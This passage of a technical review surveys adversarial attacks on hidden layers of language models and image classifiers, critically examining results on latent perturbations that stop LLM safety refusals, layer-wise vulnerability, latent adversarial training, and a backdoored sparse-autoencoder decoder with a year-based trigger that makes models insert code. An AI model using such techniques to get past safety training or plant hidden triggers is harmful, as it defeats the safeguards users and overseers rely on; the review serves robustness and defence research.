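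Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, set the attacker an exact target. He picked a random context and a random string of $t$ tokens, and then adjusted the vectors of the first $a$ tokens by gradient descent until the model's most likely continuation was that string. He put no limit on the size of the perturbation. What he varied was how many numbers the attacker could change, and he recorded $t_{\max}$, the string length at which half the attacks succeeded. It grew in proportion to $a$:

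$$t_{\max} = \kappa a.$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate for each token vector he controls. If he controls only a fraction $f$ of each vector, or if one perturbation has to work for $n$ contexts and targets at once, the formula becomes $t_{\max} = \kappa f a/n$. Fort estimated $\kappa$ for eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Dividing the width $d$ of the vectors by $\kappa$ gives the number of activations the attacker must control for each token he dictates.

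| Model | Width $d$ | $\kappa$ | $d/\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.2 |

According to Fort's summary, controlling one bit of output takes about 16 to 25 bits of input. (Each activation has 16 bits and each token carries almost as many, so these ratios are nearly the same as those in the last column.) That range roughly fits the Pythia family, but the other three models are above it, and controlling a token takes three times as many activations in Phi-1 as in Pythia-1.4B. Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B have vectors of the same width, so something other than width, perhaps the training data, must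 also matter a great deal.

In Pythia-70M, the attack lost no strength when up to 100 unrelated tokens separated the altered vectors from the output. With 2,000 tokens between them, one vector still determined about eight output tokens. Replacing whole tokens was far weaker. Fort had to replace about eight tokens to determine a single output token in this model, whereas altering a twenty-fourth of one token's vector was enough.

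None of this shows which layers are vulnerable, because all of Fort's detailed experiments perturb the embeddings, before the first transformer layer. He mentions exploratory attacks on later layers but gives no results. Casper and colleagues cite his work as evidence of sensitivity "deeper in the latent space", which goes beyond what he measured.

### Noise at every layer

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked every layer of 12 open models, which have 28 to 80 layers each. They used 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions that a well-trained model should refuse. For each request, they added random noise to the activations of one layer at a time as the model generated its answer. The models have 432 layers in total, so this produced 43,200 answers. Another model, QwQ-32B, classified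 each answer as safe or unsafe.

Let $A_i^{(l)}$ be 1 if the attack on request $i$ at layer $l$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. With $N$ requests, the team computed three rates:

$$\text{per-layer}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i^{(l)}, \qquad \text{peak-layer} = \max_l\, \text{per-layer}(l), \qquad \text{any-layer} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_l A_i^{(l)}.$$

The peak-layer rate is the attack's success rate at the most vulnerable layer. The any-layer rate is the share of requests for which the attack worked on at least one layer. The team also tried a stronger attack on four of the models, replacing the random noise with the sign of a gradient, much as FGSM does.

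| Model | Any layer, noise | Peak layer, noise | Any layer, gradient | Peak layer, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 96% | 55% | 100% | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 89% | 45% | 100% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 99% | 69% | 99% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96% | 41% | 99% | 82% |

A base model has only learned to predict text, while its Instruct version is further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The Instruct models rarely gave unsafe answers without noise, but with it they gave them almost as often as the base models did. Gu and colleagues, who describe the perturbations as "minor latent shifts", take this as evidence that safety training changes a model's outputs without making the underlying representations robust.

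The shifts are not minor. Before adding the noise $\delta$ to the activation vector $h$, the team rescaled it to have the same mean $\mu(h)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(h)$ as the activations themselves:

$$\delta' = \mu(h) + \frac{\delta - \mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(h).$$

For any vector with $d$ entries, the squared length is $d(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$, so

$$\|\delta'\|_2^2 = d\big(\mu(h)^2 + \sigma(h)^2\big) = \|h\|_2^2.$$

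The noise is exactly as long as the activation vector, which is a relative budget of 100% in the terms used for image classifiers. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so if the mean is small, adding the noise turns $h$ by about 45 degrees. The large budget explains why plain random noise is so effective here, while the same kind of noise seldom does much to an image classifier at the budgets that PGD needs. When half of the signal is noise, it is more surprising that the model still writes readable answers than that it stops refusing.

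Rescaling the noise makes sense because noise of the same absolute size can wreck one model's output and be almost harmless in another. The same paper compares rescaled noise with unscaled noise, which has a standard deviation of 1 in every model. It measures the effect by the text's perplexity, which is higher the less predictable the text is. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unscaled noise raised average perplexity from 886 to more than 620,000, while with rescaled noise it was 702. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, unscaled noise raised it only from 4.0 to 6.5.

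### How much the three rates tell us

The any-layer rate gives the attacker as many attempts as the model has layers. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct has 28. If the attack succeeded with a probability of just 8% at each of them, independently, the any-layer rate would be

$$1 - 0.92^{28} \approx 0.90,$$

which is about what the team found. So a rate near 90% is compatible with there being no especially fragile layer at all.

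The peak-layer rate of 45% is more informative. If the true rate were 8% at every layer, the best of 28 layers would reach only about 14% by chance on 100 requests, so the layers do differ. Gu and colleagues also found that many requests that broke at one layer broke at several others. Their benchmark of successful attacks contains 4,862 cases in which the judge confirmed that the normal answer was safe and the perturbed one was not. These cases come from 29,600 attempts across eight models with 296 layers in total, which gives a rough average success rate of 16% per layer. A typical layer is therefore well below the peaks in the table but still clearly vulnerable.

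The paper also claims that the peak layer accounts for most of the broken requests. This is barely true for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct under noise, where the peak layer broke 45 of the 89, and false for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it broke 41 of 96. The paper supports the claim with a strong correlation (0.8) between the two rates across models, but a correlation doesn't show how large one rate is compared with the other.

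Chance also affects the peak rates a good deal. The team reran the noise attack on Llama-3.1-8B with three random seeds. The any-layer rate hardly moved, but the peak-layer rate was 42%, 56% and 65% for the Instruct version and 66%, 60% and 55% for the base version. The base model looks much more fragile than the Instruct model with the first seed, but less fragile with the third. Differences of ten or twenty points in the noise columns are therefore not a sound basis for ranking models.

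The judge, QwQ-32B, agreed with human labels on 79% of a sample of 100 answers, which was better than the two alternatives the team tried. Its errors could inflate the any-layer rate in particular. A judge that mislabeled 5% of safe answers as unsafe, independently at each layer, would produce an any-layer rate of 76% in a 28-layer model even if no attack worked. The low rates for Instruct models without noise suggest that the judge seldom makes this mistake with ordinary refusals, but its accuracy on the odder answers that noise produces is unknown.

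### Where the peaks lie

Gu and colleagues plot the success rate at every layer but give numbers only near the peak, for six models tested on part of their benchmark. The table below lists these numbers, with layers counted from 0. The last column shows the peak after brief training against noise, which we discuss later.

| Model | Layers | Peak layer | Rate before, at and after the peak | Peak after training |
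|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 28 | 17 | 32%, 33%, 31% | layer 16, 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28 | 9 | 57%, 60%, 53% | layer 7, 28% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 28 | 27 | 40%, 44%, none | layer 14, 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 14 | 20%, 36%, 30% | layer 19, 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 32 | 23 | 40%, 40%, 40% | layer 15, 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 17 | 35%, 35%, 35% | layer 14, 30% |

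In most of these models, the layers next to the paper's "fragile layers" are about as fragile, so the weak point is a stretch of the network. Only Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct has anything like a sharp peak in fragility, and even there the drop on one side is small. The peak ranges from a third of the way through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to the last layer of the Qwen base model.

In all three pairs, the Instruct version peaks at an earlier layer than its base model, possibly because safety training adds something in the first half of the network that noise can disrupt. But all three pairs would differ in the same direction one time in four by chance, and the plateaus are so flat that the exact peak layer could easily change with the noise.

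### Depth profiles from other attacks

Two other groups searched for useful attack directions at every layer, or nearly every layer, and found different patterns of vulnerability across layers. In *CAVGAN*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to generate perturbations that make a harmful request look harmless to a classifier reading the same layer. In tests on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, the attack worked best on layers near the middle. Perturbing early layers left the text fluent but rarely stopped the model from refusing. Perturbing late layers often stopped the refusals, but the output degenerated into repeated and meaningless characters.

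How vulnerable the late layers look depends on how success is scored. One measure used by Li and colleagues counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of phrases such as "I cannot". Gibberish passes that test, which makes late layers look vulnerable. They look much less vulnerable if the answer has to be of some use. Gu's team instructed its judge to count nonsense as safe, so garbled text is unlikely to explain the late peak in the Qwen base model.

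The attack may be weak on early layers because its perturbation only has to fool a classifier at the layer where it enters, not because those layers are robust. If the model doesn't yet represent a request as harmful at layer 3, the classifier must be relying on something else, such as particular words. Masking those cues need not change how later layers represent the request. Li's team suggests that the safety mechanism forms gradually across the layers. An attack that optimises the final answer could still exploit early layers easily.

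In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) attacked sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers insert into language models. A sparse autoencoder re-encodes a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features, then decodes them into an activation vector that the rest of the model uses. The team left the language model unchanged and trained only the decoder, using 25 programming tasks, so that the model would add a harmless line that prints "Hello World" to any code it wrote. They repeated this at every layer of three models and tested each version on 139 other tasks.

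| Model | First third of layers | Middle third | Last third | Range over single layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 96.5% | 91.8% | 88.4% | 84.2–98.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 83.3% | 92.1% | 77.5% | 66.9–95.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.6% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 50.4–97.8% |

Perturbing early layers was most effective in Gemma and Llama, while middle layers worked best in Qwen. Perturbing the last third of layers was least effective in all three, plausibly because a late change leaves the model few layers in which to turn it into coherent behaviour. Success rates could also differ sharply between neighbouring layers. In Qwen, they rose from 66.9% at layer 4 to 91.4% at layer 5. In a harder version of the task, the model had to insert the line when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. Gemma did both on at least 95% of tasks at each of layers 0 to 9. This fell to 7.9% at layer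 10 but was 90.6% at layer 12.

These altered decoders change the activations far less than noise as large as the activations would. At nine layers that the team examined, the training raised the autoencoder's reconstruction error on ordinary text by at most 4.2%, so the learned shifts were probably small on such text, though they may be larger on programming tasks. This suggests that language models are sensitive to well-chosen changes at almost any depth.

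However, the profiles partly reflect the autoencoders, which came from three different projects. Ahlers and colleagues warn that differences between the models can't be attributed to the language models alone. Even the unaltered autoencoders hurt performance. Those for Llama cut the share of programming tasks it solved from 67.6% to a median of 20.1% across layers. A late layer with a poor autoencoder might look resistant only because the model can no longer write proper code.

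All three groups used Llama 3.1 8B, so it is the best test of whether the architecture determines which layers are most vulnerable. Gu's noise was most effective at layer 17 of the Instruct version, and Li's generated perturbations were most effective near the middle. The altered decoders worked best in the first third, with a peak at layer 11. Since the architecture is the same, the differences must come largely from the attacks and how the teams scored them.

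### Which layer to train against

Latent adversarial training, which Kumari and colleagues used to harden image classifiers in 2019, also offers evidence about which layers are vulnerable. If training against perturbations at one layer helps more than at another, that layer might be the weaker one. Researchers who applied the method to language models chose their layers by trial and error and settled on different ones.

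Casper and colleagues tried perturbing different layers and kept whichever gave the best combination of clean and robust performance. In transformers this was an early layer, layer 3 of 24 in the text classifier DeBERTa and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. In a ResNet-50 image classifier, they perturbed the output of the last residual block, close to the end of the network. They wanted the model to resist unforeseen problems in its ordinary inputs, rather than an attacker who can alter activations. They warn that the results are sensitive to the choice of layer.

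Later the same year, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, settled on perturbing four evenly spaced layers instead of one. In Llama models with 32 layers, the adversary perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together to elicit a specific harmful answer, while the model was trained to refuse. They also tested Llama-3-8B against PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request. PAIR succeeded 3.3% of the time after this training, compared with 14.3% after ordinary refusal training. Part of the gain may come from the embeddings, which the team also perturbed in this run.

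Perturbing several layers typically worked better than perturbing one, but each layer had its own $\ell_2$ limit, so perturbing four layers also allowed a larger total perturbation. The team tuned the limits in every experiment, which makes this less of a concern. Still, the finding is better evidence that variety helps than of where the model is weak.

Two groups have published sweeps over single layers. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, trained Mistral-7B to give consistently good answers when users rephrase a question. Layers 12 and 20 performed slightly better, but average performance barely depended on the layer. They tested paraphrases rather than attacks, so the results are only indirect evidence of which layers are most vulnerable to attack.

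In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence in favor of perturbing particular layers. They trained Qwen3-8B to disagree with 66 statements such as "I insult people" while an adversary perturbed its activations to make it agree. Afterwards the model complied with almost no harmful requests, although it had seen none in this training. When the adversary was restricted to one layer, perturbing one of layers 8 to 16 reduced the success of attacks the most, while perturbing the embedding or one of the final layers helped much less. Perturbing the embedding and four layers at once achieved the same robustness in fewer steps than perturbing any single layer.

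This result is described briefly and without figures, so it isn't clear how large the differences were. The limit on perturbation size may also have affected it. The main experiments use an $\ell_2$ limit of 6 at every layer, but each layer adds to the residual stream, so the vectors tend to grow longer with depth, and a perturbation of the same size would then be relatively weaker near the end. Limits above 1 brought little benefit, which suggests that 6 was not too small for the late layers, but the test of different limits may not have covered late layers on their own. The comparison of layers also covers only harmful requests, so a layer could appear to help because training there made the model refuse more of everything. At its chosen stopping point, the multi-layer version refused 66% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 53% before training.

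Even a solid result of this kind would not show that layers 8 to 16 are the most vulnerable. Consider the last layer, where the score of each possible next token is a weighted sum of the activations. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the weights for two tokens, an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ can change the gap between their scores by

$$\epsilon\,\|w_a - w_b\|_2.$$

The last layer can be very easy to attack and still be a poor place for adversarial training. With a large enough budget, an attacker who perturbs this layer can choose the next token. Training against the attack can do little, because no later layers remain that could learn to correct the perturbation. The model can only evade it by making the weights more alike or, as Goodfellow's networks learned to do, by making the activations larger.

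Perturbing an earlier layer during training gives the later layers a chance to learn a correction. But this helps against real prompts only if the adversary's perturbations resemble the changes those prompts cause. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers are a good compromise because the representations there capture more than surface wording but do not yet determine the answer. This explanation is reasonable, but they have not tested it.

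Gu's team did use measured vulnerability to choose where to train, adding noise at the layers where attacks had succeeded. They trained for just 20 steps, then averaged the new weights with the old ones to preserve the model's abilities. The peak success rate fell in all six models, as the table of peaks shows. The peak also moved to an earlier layer in five of them, including the Qwen base model, where it moved from the last layer to layer 14. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine which layer is weakest, since 20 steps of training can move the weakest point halfway across the network.

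The team reports no comparison with training at other layers, so it is unclear whether the fragile layers were the right ones to train. The test also used the same kind of noise as the training. Training on random noise did not make Kumari's image classifiers more robust to PGD, so resistance to noise may not protect against an attacker who searches for the most damaging direction. None of these groups has tested whether vulnerability is a good guide to where to train. That would require measuring both vulnerability and the benefit of training at every layer of the same model, with a perturbation budget scaled to each layer's activations.

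## Changing the image to disturb a chosen layer

An attacker who disturbs a hidden layer by changing only the image has the same pixel budget whichever layer he targets. This avoids the main difficulty in comparing direct attacks on different layers. But the result depends on the layers both before and after the target, and on whether the attacker's search finds the best change to the image.

### Copying another image's representation

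*Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) describes the earliest well-known version of this attack, which alters one image so that its representation at a chosen layer matches that of a second image, the guide. The researchers worked mainly with CaffeNet, an early convolutional classifier for photographs. When they targeted CaffeNet's last hidden layer, FC7, and let each pixel value change by up to 10 steps out of 255, the network gave the altered image the guide's label for 95 of 100 random pairs and the original label for none.

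The two representations matched much more closely in deep layers than in early ones. The table shows how much of the original distance between them remained after the attack.

| Layer | Numbers in the representation | Pixel budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 25 | Budget 10, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 186,624 | 79% | 66% | 45% | 78% |
| Norm2 | 43,264 | 80% | 66% | 45% | 69% |
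| FC7 | 4,096 | 32% | 12% | 5% | 12% |

Layer size may be part of the reason. CaffeNet's input has 154,587 numbers, which gives an attacker plenty of freedom to match the 4,096 numbers at FC7, but Conv2 has more numbers than the input. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Norm2 is less than a quarter the size of Conv2 and was just as hard to match. The attack also got closer to the guide at Conv3 than at Norm2, even though Conv3, which comes later, is larger.

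The last column is for an untrained network with random orthonormal weights. At FC7, the attack worked as well on this network as on the trained one. Deep layers' vulnerability to small changes in the image therefore seems to come largely from the architecture, at least in CaffeNet.

The representations of the altered images look ordinary. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and its guide had the same three nearest neighbours at FC7. The attack relies on the network's nonlinearity. When Sabour's team replaced the network with its linear approximation around the original image, the resulting images never moved more than about a fifth of the way to the guide. This is evidence that Goodfellow's explanation of adversarial examples, in which many tiny linear effects add up, does not explain this kind of attack.

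On average, 54% of the altered images also fooled other networks, but those networks seldom assigned them the guide's class. Later researchers focused on this transfer between networks because an attacker often can't see the weights of the network he wants to fool. He builds the image on a source network he can inspect and hopes it works on the target.

### The Intermediate Level Attack

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, use an ordinary attack to find a direction at a hidden layer and then push the representation as far as possible along it. The main version of the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) has three steps:

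1. Run an ordinary attack, such as repeated FGSM, on the source network for ten steps. Call the result $x'$.
2. Record how it moved the representation at layer $i$: $v = h_i(x') - h_i(x)$.
3. Go back to the clean image $x$ and spend another ten steps looking for an image $x''$ that solves

$$\max_{x''}\; \big(h_i(x'') - h_i(x)\big)^\top v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

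Since $v$ is fixed, this maximises the projection of the new movement onto the old one. The projection is the length of the new movement times the cosine of its angle to $v$, so the attacker can accept a less accurate direction in return for a longer movement. If $v$ has length 1, a movement of length 3 at 60 degrees to it has a projection of 1.5, which improves on the original 1. At 80 degrees the projection is only 0.52. The attacker can make this trade in the representation but not in the image, because the budget caps the size of the change to the image but doesn't directly cap how far the representation moves.

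The result might transfer better because the attacker follows a different gradient. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of the front part $h_i$. An ordinary attack follows $J_i^\top \nabla_z L$, where $\nabla_z L$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation, depends on all the weights after layer $i$. In step 3 the attacker follows $J_i^\top v$ instead. The source network's back part affected the choice of $v$ but has no further influence, so the attacker has less opportunity to exploit that part's peculiarities.

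Huang and colleagues trained four convolutional networks to about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and used each in turn as the source, with a budget of 0.015. They tried ILA at 7 to 13 layers per network, from the first convolution to the class scores. The table compares ILA with 20 steps of repeated FGSM. Each accuracy is an average over the other three networks, and a lower accuracy means the attack transferred better.

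| Source | Ordinary attack | ILA at the best layer | Best layer for fooling the others | Best layer for fooling the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 49.6% | 30.3% | 5th of 7 | 6th of 7 |
| SENet18 | 41.1% | 28.5% | 5th of 7 | 7th of 7 |
| DenseNet121 | 45.3% | 27.1% | 7th of 10 | 10th of 10 |
| GoogLeNet | 53.5% | 30.9% | 4th of 13 | 12th of 13 |

ILA made images from every source model transfer better. The choice of source mattered little once the attacker had picked a good layer, as the best and worst sources differed by less than four points. GoogLeNet was always the hardest target for images from the other three models, keeping 29 to 36% accuracy.

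### Best for the source and best for transfer

The last two columns of the table show that the attacker fooled the source network best by disturbing a layer at or near the class scores, but fooled other networks best by disturbing an earlier one. Choosing the earlier layer sometimes weakened the attack on the source. On ResNet18, the layer that was best for transfer left the source with 7.6% accuracy, compared with 3.3% after the ordinary attack and 1.8% after ILA at the sixth layer. Which layer is "most vulnerable" to an input attack therefore depends on which network the attacker is trying to fool.

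An attacker who can't query the target needs some way to choose the layer. Huang's team compares how far ILA and the ordinary attack move the source's representation at every layer $l$:

$$r(l) = \frac{\|h_l(x'') - h_l(x)\|_2}{\|h_l(x') - h_l(x)\|_2}.$$

They plot this curve for each layer ILA could target and choose the latest one that still produces a peak. With repeated FGSM as the first attack, this rule picked the best layer for ResNet18, SENet18 and DenseNet121. For GoogLeNet it picked the tenth layer when the fourth was best, but the other networks' average accuracy was only about one point higher with the tenth.

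The team's explanation is that, in deeper layers, the direction found by the ordinary attack is closer to one that fools many networks at once, and the rest of the source network is more nearly linear, so pushing along a single direction works better. Near the output, however, they say the source's decision boundary becomes straighter than the boundary that different networks share, and the attack starts to fit the source alone.

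Two experiments support parts of this explanation. When the team took the direction from a perturbation that fooled all four networks, ILA improved substantially in early layers but hardly at all in late ones. Some improvement was expected because this perturbation had already been fitted to the target networks, but the difference between early and late layers is still informative. The team also inserted three extra layers near the end of ResNet18. Transfer from the final layers dropped less when the extra layers had nonlinear units than when they were linear, as the third part of the explanation predicts.

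Ghose and colleagues' range for ILA, 50 to 80% of a network's depth, fits three of the four networks. If we count only layers with weights, the best layer is about 72% of the way through ResNet18, similarly deep in SENet18, and 73% of the way through DenseNet121. In both ResNet18 and DenseNet121, this layer is at the end of the third of four main stages.

The rule fails for GoogLeNet, whose best layer comes after the second of nine main modules, while the rule picks the eighth. The best layer also doesn't depend only on the architecture, since it moved from the fourth to the tenth when the first attack was DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. In a test on ImageNet photographs, Huang and colleagues targeted the fifth convolutional layer of Inception-v3, which precedes all of that network's Inception modules. The attack still worked well, reducing the accuracy of two other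 networks to 26.7% and 29.3%, compared with 50.2% and 54.6% under a competing transfer attack.

The layers attacked in DenseNet121 include a separate BN layer just before the class scores. It was not the best target for fooling either the source network or the others. This only weakly tests the idea that deep BN layers are the most vulnerable, because DenseNet121 also has BN layers inside its blocks, which were not attacked.

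Later work changed how the attacker finds the direction. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) uses the movements from many steps of the first attack, not just the last one. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues point out that the second stage of such attacks inevitably drifts away from the direction it is meant to follow, which can weaken the attack. They merge the two stages so that the attacker looks for a good direction and a large movement at the same time. Ghose and colleagues attack batch-normalised layers without using labels.

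### Hidden layers as guides against defended networks

ILA improves on ordinary attacks mainly for images that must transfer to another network. When the attacker can see all the weights of the target network, hidden layers can help in another way, by supplying a better gradient where the output gives a poor one.

Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, attach a small classifier to each residual block of a defended network. It averages each channel over the image and computes class scores from the averages. They train these classifiers on ordinary images and leave the network itself unchanged. The attacker then runs a variant of PGD on a mixture of the network's own scores $f(x')$ and those of one attached classifier $c_i$:

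$$s(x') = (1-w)\,\frac{f(x')}{m_{\text{out}}} + w\,\frac{c_i(h_i(x'))}{m_i}.$$

Here $m_{\text{out}}$ and $m_i$ are the margins by which the correct class leads in the two sets of scores. Dividing by them keeps the gradient from vanishing when the scores are very large. The attacker tries several values of $w$ between 0 and 1. Once the attached classifier is wrong, the attacker sets $w$ to zero to focus on the network's own output, because the attack succeeds only if that output is wrong.

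Yu and his co-authors chose the layer by trying each block with equal weight on the two parts. The second-to-last residual block worked best in most defended networks. The main exception was the defence by Mustafa and colleagues that reshapes hidden representations, where the sixth block from the end worked best. The table gives results for seven of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences that Yu's team tested.

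| Defence | Accuracy its developers reported | Under AutoAttack | Under LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.04% | 60.04% | 59.94% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 52.94% |
| Neural level sets (Atzmon and colleagues) | 79.67% | 40.22% | 39.77% |
| Feature scattering | 60.60% | 36.64% | 35.94% |
| Stylised adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.09% |
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.21% |
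| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32% | 0.28% | 0.03% |

AutoAttack, which does not look at hidden layers, had already found most of the falls of up to 77 points from the reported figures. LAFEAT lowered accuracy on the 20 defences by 0.1 to 2.3 points more than AutoAttack did. The largest gains were on defences whose original tests had badly overstated their robustness. Using hidden layers added almost nothing to the attack's success on well-tested defences such as adversarial weight perturbation and TRADES.

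Given this pattern, the second-to-last block may be useful to the attacker without being more fragile than its neighbours. The attached classifiers had no adversarial training, so their scores may respond to the image more readily than the network's own output does, which would give the attacker a clearer gradient. Yu and colleagues tested LAFEAT's four techniques on 14 defences, and adding a hidden layer always lowered average accuracy the most. That average includes several defences that ordinary PGD had failed to break, so the result is also consistent with a better gradient being the main benefit.

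The team tested whether hardening the hidden layers helps, as it should if those layers are the weakness. They trained two otherwise identical networks on attacked images, and in one of them also trained classifiers on the blocks' outputs to resist the attacks. Accuracy under LAFEAT was 41.26% with this extra training and 41.05% without it, a difference too small to count as evidence of a benefit. Accuracy on clean images was four points higher with the extra training. Kumari and colleagues found a much larger benefit from perturbing the activations directly during training.

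### When the attack fails to find what exists

The same problem can distort comparisons between layers. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied it in autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a shorter representation and then reconstruct the image from it. The attacker tries to make the reconstruction as different as possible from the clean image's reconstruction.

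A layer's weights stretch its input in some directions and shrink it in others. The stretching and shrinking factors are called singular values. The ratio of the largest to the smallest is the condition number, and a layer is ill-conditioned when this number is very large. During an attack, the gradient passes backwards through every layer, and a layer with singular values near zero can almost erase parts of it. The attacker then has little gradient to follow, and the network can look robust because the search stalled.

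However, a weak gradient is a sign of real robustness very close to the image. To a first approximation, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by $J\delta$, and the attacker's gradient is $J^\top u$, where $J$ contains the network's derivatives and $u$ is the gradient at the output. $J$ and $J^\top$ have the same singular values, so whatever shrinks the gradient in the backward pass also shrinks a small perturbation in the forward pass. A weak gradient is misleading when the network responds more steeply further from the image but still within the perturbation budget.

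For example, suppose that a hidden value $s$ starts at 0, the attacker can raise it to 1, and the output is $\max(0,\, 10(s - 0.5))$. The output's gradient is zero at the start, so an attack that follows this gradient makes no progress. An attacker who instead changes the image to increase $s$ can get past 0.5 and raise the output to 5.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik's team builds this idea into an attack called GRILL, which had the name ALMA in an earlier version of the paper. Let $d_i$ be the distance between the clean and attacked representations at layer $i$, and $D$ the distance between the two outputs. The attacker maximises $D \sum_i d_i$, whose gradient is

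$$\Big(\sum_i d_i\Big)\nabla D \;+\; D \sum_i \nabla d_i.$$

If $\nabla D$ vanishes, the second term still gives the attacker a direction, as long as some hidden layers respond. The gradient of a plain sum of the $d_i$ would then point in the same direction on any given image and differ only in scale. GRILL did beat the plain sum, and the paper credits the product form for much of the gain, but this advantage more likely comes from steps at which the output still provides some signal.

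The experiments compare GRILL with attacks that maximise the distance in either the output or the compressed representation. They cover five autoencoders, each attacked with a single perturbation for all images.

| Autoencoder | Ill-conditioned layers | Extra distortion from GRILL | Extra distortion with a defence running |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | Throughout | 38 to 57% | Up to 102% |
| DiffAE | Last encoder layer | 14 to 16% | Up to 15% |
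| TC-VAE | Mild | Up to 13% | Up to 35% |
| β-VAE | Mild | About none | Up to 78% |
| MAE | Mild | About none | None |

Without the defence, GRILL helped most where the conditioning was worst, as the team expected. The defence repeatedly adjusts the compressed representation towards more typical values, and the attacker took this into account. With the defence in place, GRILL also helped a lot on two models with only mildly ill-conditioned layers, so the condition numbers of the weights don't fully predict when an attack will stall. The comparison is incomplete for NVAE and DiffAE, the two models with the clearest ill-conditioning. Decoding takes a lot of computation in these models, so the team compared GRILL only with attacks on the compressed representation, not on the output.

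For NVAE, the attack grew stronger as the team increased the share of layers in the sum from 30% to 100%. Giving less weight to ill-conditioned layers, which pass the gradient on poorly, also helped. As with LAFEAT, a layer's usefulness to the attacker depends partly on how easily the attacker can optimise through it.

The team also applied GRILL to Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, two models that answer questions about images and have near-zero singular values in many layers. On 300 images, GRILL changed the meaning of Gemma's answers more than five existing attacks did. For Qwen, the paper shows only individual examples, in which the other attacks caught up with GRILL when they were allowed to change the pixels more. Qwen's apparent robustness to those attacks therefore depended on how much the attacker could change the image.

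The same remedy could be tried on Zhang and colleagues' split networks, where $\ell_2$ PGD gained suspiciously little from a larger budget. The attacker there had to optimise through a decoder that expands a narrow representation, much as in an autoencoder. Adding the distances at later layers to the attack objective would be an easy way to check whether the bottleneck protects the network or only stalls PGD.

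## A label-free attack aimed at batch-normalised layers

Ghose, Gupta and colleagues consider an attacker who has only one image and the first layers of the network, whereas the Intermediate Level Attack needs the correct label and the whole source network to find its starting direction. Their 2022 workshop paper, *Geometric Attacks on Batch Normalization*, first presented the attack as a weakness of batch-normalised networks. The full paper of 2023 extends it to layer normalisation.

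### Why batch normalisation suggests a sphere

If we leave out BN's learned scale and shift, as Ghose and colleagues do, every entry of its output $z = h_i(x)$ has mean 0 and variance 1 over the training images. With $d$ entries, the squared length therefore averages

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_2^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathbb{E}\,z_j^2 = d.$$

Individual vectors can still be much longer or shorter than this unless their entries vary more or less independently. For independent standard Gaussian entries, the variance of $\|z\|_2^2$ is $2d$. With $d = 10{,}000$, the squared length has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 141, so nearly all vectors have a length between 98 and 102. If all the entries were equal, the length would be $100\,|z_1|$, which could be close to 0 or more than 200.

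In the independent case, BN places the representations of all images close to a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ centred at the origin. Suppose also that two images are more alike when the inner product of their representations is larger. Then the point on the sphere least like $z$ is $-z$, and the attacker can aim for it without a label or a second image. If the sphere had an unknown centre $c$, the attacker would have to find $c$ first to compute the opposite point, $2c - z$.

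### Two phases of twenty steps

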